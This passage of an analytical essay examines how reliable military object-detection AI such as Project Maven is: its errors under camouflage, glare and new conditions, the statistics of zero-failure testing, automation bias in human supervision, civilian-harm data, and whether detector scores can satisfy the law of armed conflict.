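Decoys can cause false positives, and altered surfaces can cause missed objects or wrong labels. Houben and colleagues state that neural networks are generally not resilient to deliberate manipulation of their input. Ordinary concealment also causes missed targets. Ihor Matviyuk is a director of Aero Center, the Ukrainian drone maker whose head described the fully autonomous test of 2024. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged. He sells such drones, so he has no obvious reason to understate their performance, but he did not say how the company had measured it.

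Unlike the weather, an opponent responds to a detector. An error rate of 2% measured in a test applies in use only if the detector receives much the same mix of images. An opponent who discovers an image that the detector misclassifies can try to reproduce it repeatedly. The error rate then depends on the opponent's effort, so no one can calculate it from earlier tests.

Pierson (2026) warns in *Sensing the Threat* that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify equipment and use deception. The problem is greatest in targeting, where it may be necessary to tell a T-72 tank from a T-90. Pierson, a former director for analysis at the US agency that interprets satellite images, nonetheless argues that computer vision is mature and that the government is adopting it too slowly.

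Deception can also put civilians at greater risk. If military vehicles are disguised so that they no longer resemble their class, an attacking force may lower its confidence threshold or add broader labels to its target list to keep finding them. Either change would expose more civilian vehicles to attack.

### Confident errors

Some false detections score as high as correct ones, so a threshold that removes them also removes correct detections. For example, if a tractor scores 0.97 as a "tank" and the real tanks nearby score between 0.90 and 0.96, any threshold that excludes the tractor also excludes all the tanks.

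Glare produced many such errors in the drone images. Faster R-CNN had a threshold of 0.96, so it kept only its most confident detections. False detections above this threshold rose from 33 in clear images to 655 in strong glare, and precision, the share of accepted detections that were correct, fell from 97% to 51%.

The US Air Force encountered the problem in an experimental program for recognising missiles. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence official, described the test in 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at an oblique angle. When it then received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but, in Simpson's words, "confident that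 it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

This was one test of one experimental program, and Simpson did not give the number of images or explain exactly how he measured confidence. The angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together, so the test cannot show which mattered most. But the result is plausible, since Shaya later measured a similar accuracy, 26%, with a 45° difference in viewing angle alone.

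If all the scores were about 0.9 but only a quarter of the classifications were correct, recalibration with labelled images from the new sensor would lower the scores to about 0.25. A system with a high threshold would then rightly never act. Identifying which classifications were correct would still require a better network or better data.

Confidence scores sometimes fall along with accuracy. According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, distribution shift can make a detector overconfident or underconfident, and the direction can differ between classes and object sizes. In the search-and-rescue images, darkness made correct detections disappear, while glare pushed hundreds of false ones above the threshold. A user who has seen a detector stop reporting objects in one kind of bad weather therefore cannot assume that it will do the same in another.

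### Maven's accuracy in new places

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that labels objects in drone and satellite images, has the best-known accuracy figures of any military recognition system in use. Bloomberg published the figures in 2024. According to Air Force Times's account of them, Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

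Later accounts differ on the conditions behind the lowest figure. Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* gives a figure below 30% for desert terrain where the weather changes the landscape abruptly, and mentions snow separately as a hindrance. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, told The Wire China that the algorithms could not recognise objects in snow when the United States began using them in Ukraine. They also had trouble recognising tanks, and could not tell intact tanks from those that had lost their turrets. Detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30%.

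The comparison with analysts is hard to interpret. These accounts do not define a correct identification, so the 60% may be precision, recall or something else. Manson says the Maven team struggled to establish whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for people. The 84% therefore probably comes from one test. There is no published figure for analysts looking at the same scenes in snow, where they would presumably do worse too.

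Similar errors had occurred before Ukraine. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong when the military first deployed it, in Somalia. Even then, it once detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed. The algorithms later became good enough for desert conditions, but their accuracy fell to 30% or lower when the military used them in the Philippines, against a mostly green background.

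Little has been published since 2024 to replace that year's figures, and Air Force Times was still using them in 2026. Manson describes a large effort, begun in 2023, to train algorithms on Chinese ships. The military has since demonstrated one that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", and if a boat has only one camera, a drop of spray on the lens can interrupt tracking. The European test is newer and its design is published, but it measured public models rather than Maven.

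### Recognising unfamiliar input

Ideally, a system would notice that an image is unlike its training data and hold back. Developers have tried several ways of doing this:

- They derive a measure of unfamiliarity from the network's raw outputs, for example by treating an image as unfamiliar if no class gets a strong response.
- They compare the features the network computes for an object with those of its training examples, and flag the object if it is far from all of them.
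- They train a second network to compress and rebuild familiar images. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error is a warning.
- They include unfamiliar images in training and teach the network to give them low scores.

Most of this work concerns classifiers that label a whole image. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) found very few studies on object detectors. One of these used DETR, a detector family that starts from a fixed set of queries, and treated confident queries that matched no labelled object as possible unknowns. Houben and colleagues mention another design, in which a second network classifies the contents of each detected box as normal or anomalous.

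Better engineering may narrow the gaps in such checks but is unlikely to close them. If the detector ignores an unfamiliar object, a second network has no box to examine. A check based on the detector's own outputs tends to miss confident errors because those outputs look normal. Comparing features avoids some of this, but training shaped those features to separate the listed classes. A network that has learned only "tank", "truck" and "bus" may represent a tractor much as it represents a tank, so the check may miss it. The check also needs its own threshold, which developers can set using only the unfamiliar examples they have thought of.

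Weather can be hard to recognise from a picture. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* sets out to give each weather condition its own threshold, so its system had to identify the current condition. Its camera-only estimators could not reliably identify fog. Fog was also the only condition in the paper's bad-weather dataset in which a single threshold for all weather missed too many objects.

Some conditions are easier to measure directly with instruments. Vinaykumar and Kamasani suggest a light sensor on the aircraft, so that operators know when it is too dark for the detector. The aircraft's software can also estimate the viewing angle from its height and attitude instruments. A developer could forbid any pre-set attack outside the light levels and angles that the tests covered. This would be a cheap and fairly dependable safeguard, but only against the conditions that someone thought to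 measure, so it would not prevent the detector from mistaking a tractor for a target in daylight.

### Wider training data, more sensors and retraining

Developers can reduce many of these errors, sometimes by a lot. The table lists some measured gains. The three rows on fog and haze come from *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, which compares earlier work. They give mAP out of 100 under the lenient overlap rule.

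| Remedy | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on moderately darkened images | People found by YOLOv11 in the darkest artificial images | 0% | 18.8% |
| The same | People found by YOLOv11 in real night images | 2 of 759 | 4 of 759 |
| Blanking out the background | Vehicles named correctly in new radar scenes | 22.8% | 30.8% |
| Adapting the network to unlabelled foggy images (2018) | Artificial fog | 18.8 | 27.6 |
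| A later version of this method (2023) | Artificial fog | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| Filters that adjust each image before detection | Hazy photographs | 28.8 | 37.1 |

The 2023 result is impressive because a detector trained on labelled foggy images scored only 45.6. But the fog was artificial, and in the darkness experiment the improvement on artificial images almost disappeared on real ones.

Training a model for one condition can make it perform worse in others. After training on darkened images, RT-DETR became noticeably worse in 17 of the 24 other altered conditions and lost three points on clear images. Faster R-CNN, after the same training, improved slightly on average across those 24 conditions.

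Adding variety to the training images can reduce accuracy if the number of images stays the same. When Shaya tested a network at 45°, training at 30° alone gave 71.0% accuracy. Splitting the same number of images between 15° and 30° reduced this to 63.9%, because fewer of them came from 30°, the angle closer to 45°. Developers with a limited budget may therefore do better to collect images from the conditions they expect than to cover as many conditions as possible, though military developers would have to predict where and how the next battle will take place.

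Adding a thermal camera or radar can help in darkness, because thermal cameras do not need visible light and radar works at night and through cloud. Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend thermal cameras for night searches but did not test one. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* found that temperature readings made a person detector more accurate but worsened its calibration. Other sensors do not remove the problem of unfamiliar conditions. Shaya's networks used radar and still failed when the scene or the angle changed.

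Frequent retraining helped Maven. In Ukraine, the team gathered new satellite images, including some of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv, and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms. The detection scores of 10 to 30% began to recover, although Manson gives no final figure. The work took time, and she points out that algorithms matched to the terrain and the enemy's equipment matter most in the opening days of a war.

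It is also expensive and slow to organise. The American agency that oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. Pierson reports that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the images they need for retraining, and that approval procedures freeze a model at the version that passed. Quicker approval would let developers respond sooner to a new kind of camouflage or a change of season. But retraining changes a network's scores, so the old threshold and test results may not apply to the new version.

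## Testing and human supervision

If a tester shows a detector 300 civilian vehicles and it flags none as targets, its true false-alarm rate may still be above zero. A detector that wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in 200 would pass this test without an error about 22% of the time. How much an error-free test can prove depends on the number of trials and whether they are independent.

### The rule of three

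Let *p* be the true error rate and *n* the number of trials.

1. The chance of no error in one trial is 1 − *p*.
2. If the trials are independent, the chance of no error in all of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.
3. The tester looks for the error rate at which a clean test would have a chance of only 5%, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.
4. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.
5. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

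If the true error rate were higher than 3/*n*, the test would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is lower. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, gives the same formula and the table's figures for 20 and 50 trials.

| Trials without an error | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|
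| 1 | 95% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Testers of expensive products often want to run fewer trials. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The zero-failure formula requires 22, so the smaller number must depend on a further assumption, such as knowledge from earlier tests.

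Even 3,000 trials may be too few for a weapon. On the road with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, a detector that finds 90% of the targets needs a false-alarm rate below 0.019% if 99% of its detections are to be correct. To demonstrate that rate, a tester would need to run the detector on about 16,000 civilian vehicles in a row without a false alarm.

### Nine hundred frames of one truck

Counting video frames as separate trials can overstate how thoroughly a detector has been tested. UxSAI's *Synthetic Data Generation for Computer Vision (CV) Model Development*, a call for artificial training images, requires vendors to supply 30-second videos at 30 frames per second, or 900 frames each. If a detector made no errors on one such video and each frame counted as a trial, the rule of three would put its error rate below 0.33%. But if the video shows one truck in the same light throughout, it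 is closer to a single trial, after which the error rate could still be as high as 95%.

Survey statisticians correct for similarity within groups of observations by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. With a correlation of 0.1, the 900 frames are equivalent to about 10 independent ones, and with a correlation of 0.5, to two. Ten flights over the same range on the same day are not independent trials either, because they share the same vehicles, ground and weather.

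*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found similar problems in the safety results that AI developers publish. Some of the reported zeros came from repeated attempts at the same task, which cannot simply replace independent trials. The paper adds that readers can interpret a count only if they know how the cases were chosen and what was defined as an error. For a vehicle detector, a tester would have to state which roads the vehicles came from and whether a correct label on a badly placed box counted as a success.

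The result also applies only to one version of the network at one threshold. UxSAI wants models that can "adapt to new targets and environments", and in its 2025 call it requested updates that can reach the drones over poor radio links. Old test results are still some evidence about a lightly retrained network, which will probably behave much like its predecessor, but a tester cannot use the formula to decide how much weight to give them. A team that updated its network every week and wanted to show an error rate below 0.1% from scratch each time would need about 156,000 error-free trials a year.

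Repeated testing also gives bad versions more chances to pass. Suppose ten successive versions all have a true error rate of 1%, and each must complete a fresh test of 300 trials without an error. Each version has a 4.9% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 40%.

### What 85% would mean

In the 2025 UxSAI call, one military buyer wanted such models to have precision, recall and F1 above 85%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), so any model with both above 85% also meets the F1 condition. The buyer also planned to compare false-alarm rates, record which classes each model confuses, and check how often the software splits one object's track or mixes up the tracks of two objects.

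The call does not specify a minimum number of test images or a mix of objects. It also asks vendors to report the confidence levels their models achieve and explain why these are good. That could favour overconfident detectors if the evaluators treated higher confidence as better.

According to SOFWERX's *Computer Vision Inference Engine and Model Training for Unmanned Systems Assessment Event*, 12 of 100 submissions reached the briefing stage. Government evaluators then ran models through their own test process, which is much better evidence than a vendor's own figures. However, UxSAI had asked vendors to supply testing data with their models. If the evaluators relied on that data, the vendors still had some control over how hard the test was. The summary gives no scores.

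The call does not require an attack to follow a detection, and 85% may be adequate for software that points out boats for an operator to check. If an action did follow each detection, a model with exactly 85% precision would act on the wrong object 15 times in 100, and ten independent actions would have about a 20% chance of all being correct. Acting on such a detection would make sense only if a wrong action were less than 5.7 times as bad as a missed target.

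Those figures also assume the same mix of objects as in the test. If half the test objects were targets, a model that just met both limits would wrongly flag 15% of the non-targets. On the road with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, it would flag 17 targets and 147 other vehicles, so about nine in ten of its actions would be against the wrong vehicle.

### A proposal for certification

In *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*, Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, propose a broader assessment than a pass mark. It would rate qualities such as safety and robustness from level 1 to level 5 at every stage, from the written requirements to monitoring in use. For robustness, level 1 means informal testing in a few scenarios, and level 3 requires systematic tests with measured limits on performance. Level 4 adds statistical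 guarantees and monitoring in use, and level 5 requires mathematical proofs about the system.

One example system detects drones with cameras, radar, radio receivers and microphones, then alerts operators or triggers countermeasures. Researchers test the image-based part with artificial pictures in which they control the aircraft, the terrain, the weather and distractions such as birds. They measure how uncertain the model is, usually by comparing several networks, and generate more pictures like those that caused high uncertainty. Then they retrain the model and measure again.

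The paper reports preliminary results in which the model was more often wrong when its uncertainty was high, but gives no figures. It also does not specify how much uncertainty should stop the system from acting, or how much testing would be "enough".

Darling and colleagues list four kinds of terrain and four kinds of light. Adding five types of aircraft and five kinds of weather would give 400 combinations, and running 300 trials of each to apply the rule of three would take 120,000 trials. Artificial pictures make that many trials practical, but testers still have to show that an error-free result also holds for real pictures. Each round of retraining also produces a model that needs a new test.

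### Sending low scores to a person

If testing cannot show that a detector is reliable enough to act alone, a person might catch the remaining errors. The usual forms of human supervision give that person different opportunities to do so.

| Arrangement | False detections a person can catch | If nobody responds in time |
|---|---|---|
| Referral of low scores | Only those with low scores | High-scoring detections go ahead |
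| Approval of every strike | Any | No strike |
| Veto | Any | The strike goes ahead |

Referring only some detections to an analyst saves the most work. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, describes a version designed for the US Army, which expects thousands of targets a day in a large war. If each check took two minutes, 3,000 detections would need 100 hours of analysts' time. In this design, a program selects the detections an analyst must check, using graded rules that take account of the detector's score and the commander's tolerance for risk. High-scoring detections can skip this check, but a person must still authorise every attack.

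The scheme catches errors only when they have low scores. In strong glare, Faster R-CNN made hundreds of high-scoring false detections, and a system that referred only scores below 0.96 would have sent none of them to an analyst. Lowrance and colleagues treat a softmax score as the probability that a target is present, so a badly calibrated detector would also refer the wrong cases. A commander under attack may accept more risk, in which case analysts would check fewer detections when smoke and haste make mistakes more likely.

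The officer who gives the final authorisation could still stop a false detection. But that officer also has to consider the law, the rules of engagement and the choice of weapon, and may assume that somebody has already checked what the object is. For missed targets, which have no score, Lowrance and colleagues recommend that analysts search some images without cues from the software. Analysts could check a random sample of high-scoring detections in the same way.

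Referral during a flight also needs a radio link, but a system can give some warnings before launch. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) simulated a drone that estimates how likely it is to meet its user's goals in conditions such as strong wind. They cite an earlier experiment with simulated delivery vehicles, in which such estimates helped supervisors decide which tasks to assign. The estimates could also help soldiers, who Conlon and colleagues note may get only ten days' training on a small drone. But an estimate of whether a drone can complete its mission does not show whether it will classify a particular object correctly, such as by telling a tank from a tractor.

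### Approving every strike

A person who approves every strike also sees the high-scoring detections. The main weakness of this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested how a robot's advice affected the decisions of 135 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, four with a symbol for enemies and four with a symbol for civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had told them that it could be wrong, agreed or disagreed at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

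The participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely above chance. Those who rated the robot as more intelligent changed their answers more often. Those who had been less sure of their first answer also did so more often, and they did not become surer afterwards.

The task tested memory for very brief images, and Holbrook and colleagues did not intend it to represent how armed forces identify targets. Deferring to the robot would have improved participants' results if it had usually been right. But participants never learned which answers were correct, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless. Drone operators can face the same problem when a strike destroys the evidence along with the target. Haste does not explain why participants changed their minds, since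 they could spend as long as they liked on the final picture.

Other experiments have had similar results. In *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, participants had to pick out a terrorist from scanning results. None of those who decided alone chose person C, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had named C. Almost two thirds still chose somebody else.

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased AI kept making the same kind of error after the researchers removed the AI. An operator's check on a detector helps most when the two make errors independently. If 15% of detections are wrong and the operator independently overlooks a fifth of these, only 3% get through, but nearly all 15% may get through if the operator has learned to make the same errors as the detector.

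*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes how, in 1988, the combat system of the American warship USS Vincennes displayed an Iranian airliner with the icon of a fighter jet. The crew had data that contradicted the icon but shot the airliner down, killing 290 people. Crootof considers automation bias a primary cause. According to Kraus, an officer who more recently used Project Maven described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept."

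Approval can also fail when the detection is correct. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A man named Barakat later said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. The attack killed his friends and blew off his arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If his account is right, the deadly mistake was treating the vehicle as a threat, and a precision test would still count the detection as a success because the object was a vehicle.

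### Seconds to decide

Operators defending against drones have 30 to 90 seconds to tell small drones from birds and civilian aircraft, according to NAVAIR (2026), the US Navy's aviation command. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* considers a pilot who supervises several armed drones and receives a list of targets from them during combat. The pilot could easily overlook a civilian aircraft on the list, and automation bias would make that more likely.

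How long people spend on each check is harder to establish. On its record day in support of Ukraine, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps passed along 267 possible targets with Maven's help, according to Kraus. That is an average of one every 5.4 minutes over 24 hours. Each check may have taken much longer, since many people could work in parallel, or as little as ten seconds.

Lack of time has worse effects when an operator can only veto a strike than when the operator must approve it, because a strike that needs no approval goes ahead if the operator is distracted or the link fails. Darling and colleagues point out that operators who receive too many false alarms become less vigilant and may ignore real threats. If nine alarms in ten are false, as on the road in the 85% example, an operator may stop examining them properly, and under a veto the weapon then attacks.

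### Maven in Somalia

Experiments cannot show what happens to civilians when an army introduces such software. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the casualty monitor Airwars, examines this in Somalia by comparing alleged American strikes in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived at an airbase there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts. The deaths per strike in the table are calculated from these counts.

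| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilian deaths, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the threefold rise in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose less, from roughly 9 in 64 to 31 in 153, and a difference that size could easily arise by chance.

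The Pentagon loosened its rules for drone strikes during the same period. In 2017, it lowered the threshold for strikes, let lower-ranking commanders approve them, and required less certainty that civilians would be safe (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). Each change could have increased both strikes and deaths without any AI. The analysis has no comparison group, such as a similar area with the new rules but without Maven.

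It is also unclear how much anyone used Maven at first. Kraus reports that special operators in Somalia found the software useless and disconnected it, and began using it only later, with a contractor's help. Some strikes counted as "after Maven" may therefore not have involved it. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Shabibi acknowledges that this makes it almost impossible to establish AI's role in civilian harm.

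The analysis supports the narrower conclusion Shabibi draws, that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. This matters because supporters of such systems often promise that they will reduce harm. A spokesperson for Palantir, which took over much of the work after Google left the project, replied that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians. In the reply as Bot Mutiny quotes it, the spokesperson neither disputes the counts nor offers other figures. The article included no response from the Pentagon.

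### The comparison with human error

Soldiers don't have to classify 3,000 vehicles without a mistake before going on duty. Tired, frightened or badly informed people have killed many civilians, so a detector could make many errors and still do better than they do. If it did, a rule that keeps people in charge would lead to more deaths.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that found misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. In August 2021, an American strike there killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after operators misread ambiguous information.

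A strike in Somalia on 1 April 2018 shows that such errors can happen even with plenty of video. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes an American team watching live footage of people getting into a pickup and noting each "adult male". The team mistook 22-year-old Luul Dahir Mohamed and her four-year-old daughter Mariam for one man, and the strike killed them both. A military investigation found that some team members were inexperienced but that the team had followed standard procedures. The strike took place during Airwars' "after Maven" period, although The Intercept attributes the mistake to people.

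Some of Maven's supporters make stronger claims. Kraus quotes one team member's view that "the machine can't be worse than a human", and another's that earlier use of Maven would have saved the ten Afghan civilians. The first claim is false in general, since analysts did clearly better than Maven in the figures Bloomberg published. The second might be true, but it concerns a case that people are known to have got wrong. In a test of only such cases, the machine can't do worse than people and will look better whenever it gets one right, so a fair test must also include cases that people got right.

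Better identification would not prevent every human error. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (2022), which analysed thousands of incidents, describes a pilot who linked correct information about a threat to the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly forces. An object detector might have labelled everything at that location correctly without revealing the pilot's error.

A fair comparison would test people alone, a detector alone, and people with a detector on the same scenes. Everyone would get the information and time available in combat, so some of the people would have to be tired and hurried. The people would also need their radio reports and local knowledge, because a test on isolated images removes one of their main advantages. The scenes should come from the places where the weapon would operate and include realistic numbers of civilian vehicles, and the testers would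 have to know what each object really was.

A test comparing human operators with a detector would have to be large. If people wrongly flag 2% of civilian vehicles and the detector wrongly flags 1%, a tester would have to show each about 2,300 independent civilian vehicles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tester should also record whether errors coincide, because a thousand drones with the same network may all attack the same kind of tractor, while different operators make different mistakes.

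Error rates alone would not show which arrangement harms fewer civilians, because automation can change the number of attacks. If a detector is wrong half as often as people but its speed leads an army to strike four times as often, the number of wrong strikes doubles. Researchers would need the total numbers of strikes and civilian deaths, and a record of which strikes used AI and for what. Such records are hard to get. When Airwars asked about an American strike of 2 February 2024 that killed a young man named Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a military spokesperson said there was no indication that AI had played any part in the targeting, which outsiders have no way to check.

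## Whether a score can satisfy the law of armed conflict

A detector that misidentified fewer vehicles than soldiers do could still lead to unlawful attacks, because the law of armed conflict protects many things that a detector labels correctly. This law, also called international humanitarian law (IHL), applies to autonomous weapons just as it does to rifles, and even governments that oppose new rules accept this. Governments disagree about what the law requires of people who leave the last step of an attack to software, and about whether new rules are needed.

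### The rules on attack

Many of the relevant rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Türkiye have not joined it, but customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, commits them to many of the same rules. The ICRC's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* applies these rules to weapons that select their own targets.

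Under the principle of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians directly taking part in hostilities, and military objectives. They must not attack soldiers who are surrendering or whose wounds have left them defenceless. An object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. All other objects are civilian.

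Under Article 50, attackers must treat a person as a civilian if the person's status is in doubt. Under Article 52, they must presume that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or a school, is not in military use if there is doubt about its use.

The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 also requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, taking both military and humanitarian considerations into account.

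| Rule | What the attacker has to judge | What a detector's score can contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Distinction | Whether this person or object is a lawful target now | Evidence of what it looks like |
| Doubt | Whether the evidence is strong enough to attack | One piece of that evidence |
| Proportionality | Whether the expected civilian harm is excessive | Very little, unless the detector also finds people nearby |
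| Precautions | Whether another check, another weapon or a warning is feasible | A reason to look again, if the score is low |

### A correct label and a lawful target

Some objects are military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Recognising one correctly is most of what is needed to show that it is a lawful target. Other objects become military objectives only temporarily. The ICRC's examples include a hotel that houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then goes back to carrying passengers before the weapon strikes. The bus looks the same throughout, so a detector would give it the same label and a similar score.

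Suppose 97% of the tanks in an area are lawful targets and the rest are wrecks, but only 30% of the trucks are lawful targets, because the others carry food or families. Suppose also that every object the detector mislabels is civilian. The probability that a labelled object is a lawful target is then the probability that the label is right, multiplied by 97% if the label is "tank" or 30% if it is "truck".

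| Probability that the label is right | "Tank" is a lawful target | "Truck" is a lawful target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 27% |
| 99% | 96% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 30% |

Better recognition can raise the figure for trucks to at most 30%. Raising the confidence threshold does not help, because the remaining 70% are trucks that the detector has labelled correctly.

The figures for tanks are also limited, because destroying a burnt-out tank usually offers no military advantage. Maven at first could not tell wrecks from working tanks in Ukraine, but this is a recognition problem that better training could reduce.

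The propane tanks that the Zaporizhzhia drone had reportedly learned to recognise were harder to assess as targets. A camera can show that an object is a propane tank, but somebody has to find out whether the tank supplies an army or only local drivers.

A person's legal status can depend on intent. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. If he takes them to sell for his own profit, he keeps his protection, but if he takes them to help the enemy, he loses it for as long as he is doing so. The image label "armed person" would be correct in both cases.

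A soldier's status can also change within seconds. A soldier laying down a rifle and raising his hands may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it. Adding a class for white flags would not solve this problem, because states disagree about what the flag means. France and Belgium are among the states that treat it as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a wish to negotiate.

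Ukraine's reported 2024 battlefield test shows how crude a rule for attacking people can be. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* quotes the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy as saying that "everything it sees will be killed". Operators flew drones in afterwards and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. If his account is right, the attackers relied on there being no civilians in the area. But even where there are only soldiers, some may be wounded or trying to surrender.

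### Whether doubt can be a number

Attackers are almost never certain, so the doubt rule cannot forbid every attack made with some doubt. The ICRC writes that in case of doubt, attackers must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", so evidence short of certainty can be enough. An officer who attacks on strong evidence and holds back on weak evidence is applying a threshold, even if he could not state it.

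The best argument for using a number is that two officers may both call their evidence sufficient when one is 70% sure and the other 99%. If a ministry required 99%, it could check afterwards whether its strikes had met that standard.

The ICRC objects that decisions about who is a combatant and what is a military objective are hard to reduce entirely to a quantitative formula. This is partly because doubt depends on everything the attacker knows or could reasonably find out, including radio reports that do not affect a detector's score.

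The evidence needed for a strike also depends on the circumstances. A truck speeding towards a checkpoint leaves no time for another look, while a parked one may allow an hour of observation. Under the cost-based rule, the chance to look again raises the threshold for striking. Article 57 has a similar effect, because it requires an attacker to check further when feasible. A single fixed threshold would be too strict for the speeding truck or too lax for the parked one.

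A purely numerical standard could also permit attacks based only on statistics about a group. If intelligence officers establish that 98% of the trucks on a road carry ammunition, a 95% standard would let a commander attack any of them without learning anything about that particular truck. The ICRC rejects classifying objects in advance in this way, at least when they are not military by nature, because attackers must keep checking the proposed target. Unlike a group statistic, a detector's score comes from an image of the vehicle itself, but that image shows little about how the vehicle is used.

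The presumption about objects also fits some detector errors badly. By its wording, it concerns whether a normally civilian object is in military use. An attacker who is unsure whether something is a tank or a tractor cannot tell whether the presumption applies, because it applies only if the object is a tractor. The duty to verify targets covers this kind of doubt better. A calibrated score is more useful under that duty because it measures how often the detector confuses similar-looking objects.

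In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose setting risk thresholds for a whole weapon instead of for each target. They would estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, consider how good the evidence for these estimates is, and compare the result with the risk a community will accept. They want a forum of many interested groups to set that level, but acknowledge that the community is hard to define internationally. Armies and the civilians who live under their drones would probably choose very different levels.

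A confidence score can reasonably serve as a minimum requirement for an attack. A commander could forbid any attack when the calibrated probability that the label is right is below 0.99, and also require other evidence that the object is a lawful target. The commander could then consider an attack if the score were 0.99 or higher, but that score would not make the attack lawful.

### Judging strikes before launch

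A commander who orders a pre-set action has to judge its lawfulness without knowing what the weapon will find. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and the user must ensure that every possible strike complies with the law, wherever and whenever the weapon is active. Hardly any weapon could meet this standard if it were taken literally, because any weapon can malfunction. Elsewhere the ICRC uses more workable terms, asking users to account for "reasonably foreseeable" changes and to be "reasonably satisfied" that an attack will not be indiscriminate.

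For example, an attack is indiscriminate if a commander sets a weapon to attack troop carriers in a place where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. On the road with 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 2% would wrongly flag about 20 civilian vehicles. A commander who knew this could hardly call strikes on them unforeseeable. At a rate of 0.001%, the expected number would be about 0.01, and recognition errors would be a much weaker reason to call the attack indiscriminate. IHL does not specify a rate between these two at which the attack becomes lawful.

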